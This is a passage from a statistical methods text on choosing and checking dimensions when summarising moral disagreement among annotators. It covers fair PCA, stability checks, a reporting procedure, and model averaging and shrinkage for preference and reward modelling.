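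Equal group sizes don't guarantee equally good descriptions either. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied principal component analysis to photographs of faces and found larger errors for women than for men, even when they sampled both equally. Some groups are harder to summarise, so Samadi and colleagues compare each group's error in the shared space with its error in the best space of the same dimension for that group alone. They call the difference the group's loss and look for the shared space that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. In the best solution, both groups have the same average loss.

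That solution is hard to compute exactly, but their algorithm matches the larger of its two group losses by using at most one extra dimension. Fairness can therefore justify keeping one more dimension than a rule based on average error would select. If one group disagrees mainly about punishment and the other mainly about religion, a single dimension has to fit one group better than the other, and adding a second can fit both.

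A milder approach adds a penalty for the largest group loss to the average error. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, show that, under certain conditions, this is the same as ordinary principal component analysis with more weight on the groups that the shared space describes badly. For small penalties, the largest loss typically falls in proportion to the penalty, while the average error rises in proportion to the square of the penalty. A penalty one tenth the size then gives a tenth of the improvement but only a hundredth of the increase in average error. In other cases, small penalties change nothing.

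Xu and colleagues' model gives every group an average of zero, which removes the gap between the groups' averages. Their method can protect a minority whose members disagree among themselves about unusual things, but it would not recover the dimension in the table above. If the analyst knows who belongs to the minority, it is better to compare the two groups' average answers directly. With 10 minority members and 190 others, a test on all 30 items would detect the gap in nearly every sample, although factorisation would miss it.

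Analysing each group separately gives every group the dimensions that describe it best. However, with only the 10 minority members, the analysis could detect only dimensions with a strength above 2.73, and the dimensions found in different groups need not correspond. Subtracting each group's own averages also removes the difference between those averages. Samadi and colleagues warn that separate models for different groups raise legal and ethical concerns, and *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis* (2019) favours a shared space for statistical and ethical reasons.

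*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) summarises a population with a few representative rankings instead of dimensions. One of its criteria is that the summary should preserve the share of people who rank an option at or above a given place. This limits how far a summary can distort a minority's share, but small summaries remain coarse. With ten rankings of equal weight, each represents 10 per cent of the population, so giving a 5 per cent minority its own ranking would double its share.

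### Checking whether the dimensions are stable

To check stability, the analyst randomly divides the annotators into two halves, repeats the whole analysis on each, and compares either the individual axes or the spaces they span. Doing this with several random divisions is better than using only one.

The congruence coefficient compares axes. If a and b are the loadings of the same items in the two halves, it is

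Σab ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

A value of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. The sign doesn't matter, because the direction of an axis is arbitrary. Psychologists commonly treat two dimensions as practically identical when the value is above 0.95.

Principal angles compare two spaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If all the angles are zero, the spaces are the same.

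Congruence and principal angles can disagree. The four cases in the first table of ratings had two equally good solutions with different axes. Matching those axes in order gives congruences of only 0.82 and 0.58, yet the principal angles are all zero. The same can happen between samples when two dimensions are about equally strong, because small chance differences then rotate the axes. The names given to the dimensions may therefore change between samples even when the number of dimensions and the space they span are stable.

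The reverse happens in the running example, where some samples of 200 annotators give two dimensions and others three, while the first axis barely moves. If such a sample is split into halves of 100, the expected congruences, again from large-sample approximations, are about 0.93 for the first dimension, 0.72 for the second and close to zero for the third. The second dimension is real and easy to detect, but its congruence would fall well short of 0.95. Loadings fitted to all 200 annotators are more accurate than this comparison suggests, because each half has only 100.

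With few items, some agreement between spaces is unavoidable. For example, any two three-dimensional spaces for four items share at least two directions. The analyst should therefore compare the angles between the spaces with those from shuffled data.

Stopping a fit too early can also cause instability. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared reward direction in Community Alignment from ten sets of random starting values. The ten directions had an average cosine similarity (the same measure as congruence) of 0.82 after 1,500 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000.

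The team found that labels can be unstable too. They had two language models write texts illustrating the same concepts and derived a direction for each concept from each model's texts. The two directions for "repetition" had a cosine similarity of −0.25, so the same reward direction could appear to favour repetition when compared with one model's direction and to oppose it when compared with the other's.

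Agreement between random halves does not show that a dimension reflects values because, as *Risky Business* points out, false dimensions replicate easily when the samples have similar distributions of answers. A harder test is to repeat the study, with the same sample size, in a population with different agreement rates. A difficulty factor should change there, but a dimension that reflects a real value need not.

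### A reporting procedure

Published studies often report one or two rules for choosing the number of dimensions, then the number kept. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian attitudes, Kaiser's rule gave 19 dimensions for 77 items and the scree plot gave six. The researchers dropped items with weak loadings, repeated the analysis ten times, and ended with four dimensions. Each round changed the set of items analysed in the next, so the final number depends on the rule for dropping items as well as on participants' answers.

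*Focus group-supported development and psychometric exploration of an instrument* gives a fuller account of a questionnaire on physical exertion among nursing students. It lists the results of several methods for the 30 items, ranging from 2 to 15 dimensions, so readers who disagree with the researchers' choice of three can see the alternatives. The researchers chose three partly for theoretical reasons and partly because the four-dimensional solution contained an impossible estimate.

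A report on moral disagreement could follow these steps:

1. Before collecting data, state the purpose, the main retention rule with all its settings, and the weakest dimension worth keeping. Preacher and colleagues also advise naming a few plausible numbers of dimensions at this stage.
2. Show the eigenvalues next to those of comparison data with the same numbers of annotators and items, and the same gaps.
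3. Give the number of dimensions under several other rules and settings.
4. Show the subsampling curve, including the spread at each sample size.
5. Report how much each dimension improves the prediction of held-out answers, with a standard error. Repeat this for any group that the results are supposed to represent.
6. Report the congruences and principal angles between random halves, and publish the loadings.

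For the third step, the analyst can run every reasonable combination of choices, called a multiverse analysis. Three rules, two kinds of correlation, two ways of centring and two ways of excluding careless annotators make 24 analyses. The results show how much the number of dimensions depends on these choices, but they are not independent evidence, because all the analyses use the same answers. Including rules with known faults, such as Kaiser's, only widens the range of results.

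An analyst has to choose the main rule before seeing the results, because anyone with 24 results can usually find one that matches a favoured theory. Atari and colleagues could have described the MFQ-2 as having six dimensions by theory and five to seven by parallel analysis. For the idealised running example, a short report might read: "We chose held-out likelihood in advance, and it gives two dimensions. Parallel analysis and AIC also give two, and BIC gives one. The second dimension lowers the held-out deviance by 90, with a standard error of 30. With 200 annotators, we could not have detected a dimension weaker than about 1.4."

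### Averaging, shrinkage or one fixed set of dimensions

When several numbers of dimensions are plausible, the analyst can average the models' predictions instead of choosing one model. A common method weights each model in proportion to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AIC or BIC minus the lowest value among the models. The axes themselves should not be averaged, because those of different models may not correspond.

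The result of averaging models also depends on the rule used to weight them. In the running example, BIC gives 98 per cent of the weight to the one-dimensional model and 2 per cent to the two-dimensional one, while AIC gives about 88 per cent to the two-dimensional model and 12 per cent to the three-dimensional one. An analyst who averages still has to choose a penalty or set the weights by held-out prediction.

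Shrinkage also makes the exact number of dimensions kept matter less. It suits prediction but can be unfair to minorities. If the analyst knows the axis of the 5 per cent minority exactly and has 30 answers from each person, the shrinkage that minimises the average error multiplies each estimated position by 0.285 ÷ 1.285 = 0.22. A typical minority member, whose true position is 0.95d from the average, would appear at only 0.21d, making them look much more like the majority. A model that allows for two separate groups would do better than one that shrinks everyone towards the overall average.

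A fixed, readable set of dimensions is easier to discuss and audit, and later studies can place new people on the same axes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) argues for reward models built from a few readable components. It adapts such a model to a person using about 50 examples, then uses it to train an AI system to follow that person's preferences. Someone who objects to the system's behaviour can look for the component responsible, which is much harder when the prediction is an average over several models with different axes.

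An analyst building a personalised AI system could combine the two approaches, using averaging or shrinkage for predictions and publishing a small fixed set of dimensions as a description. The analyst should also report how much accuracy is lost by using only that set, both overall and for each group. The fixed set needs refitting from time to time because it cannot represent disagreements that arose after the researchers chose its items.
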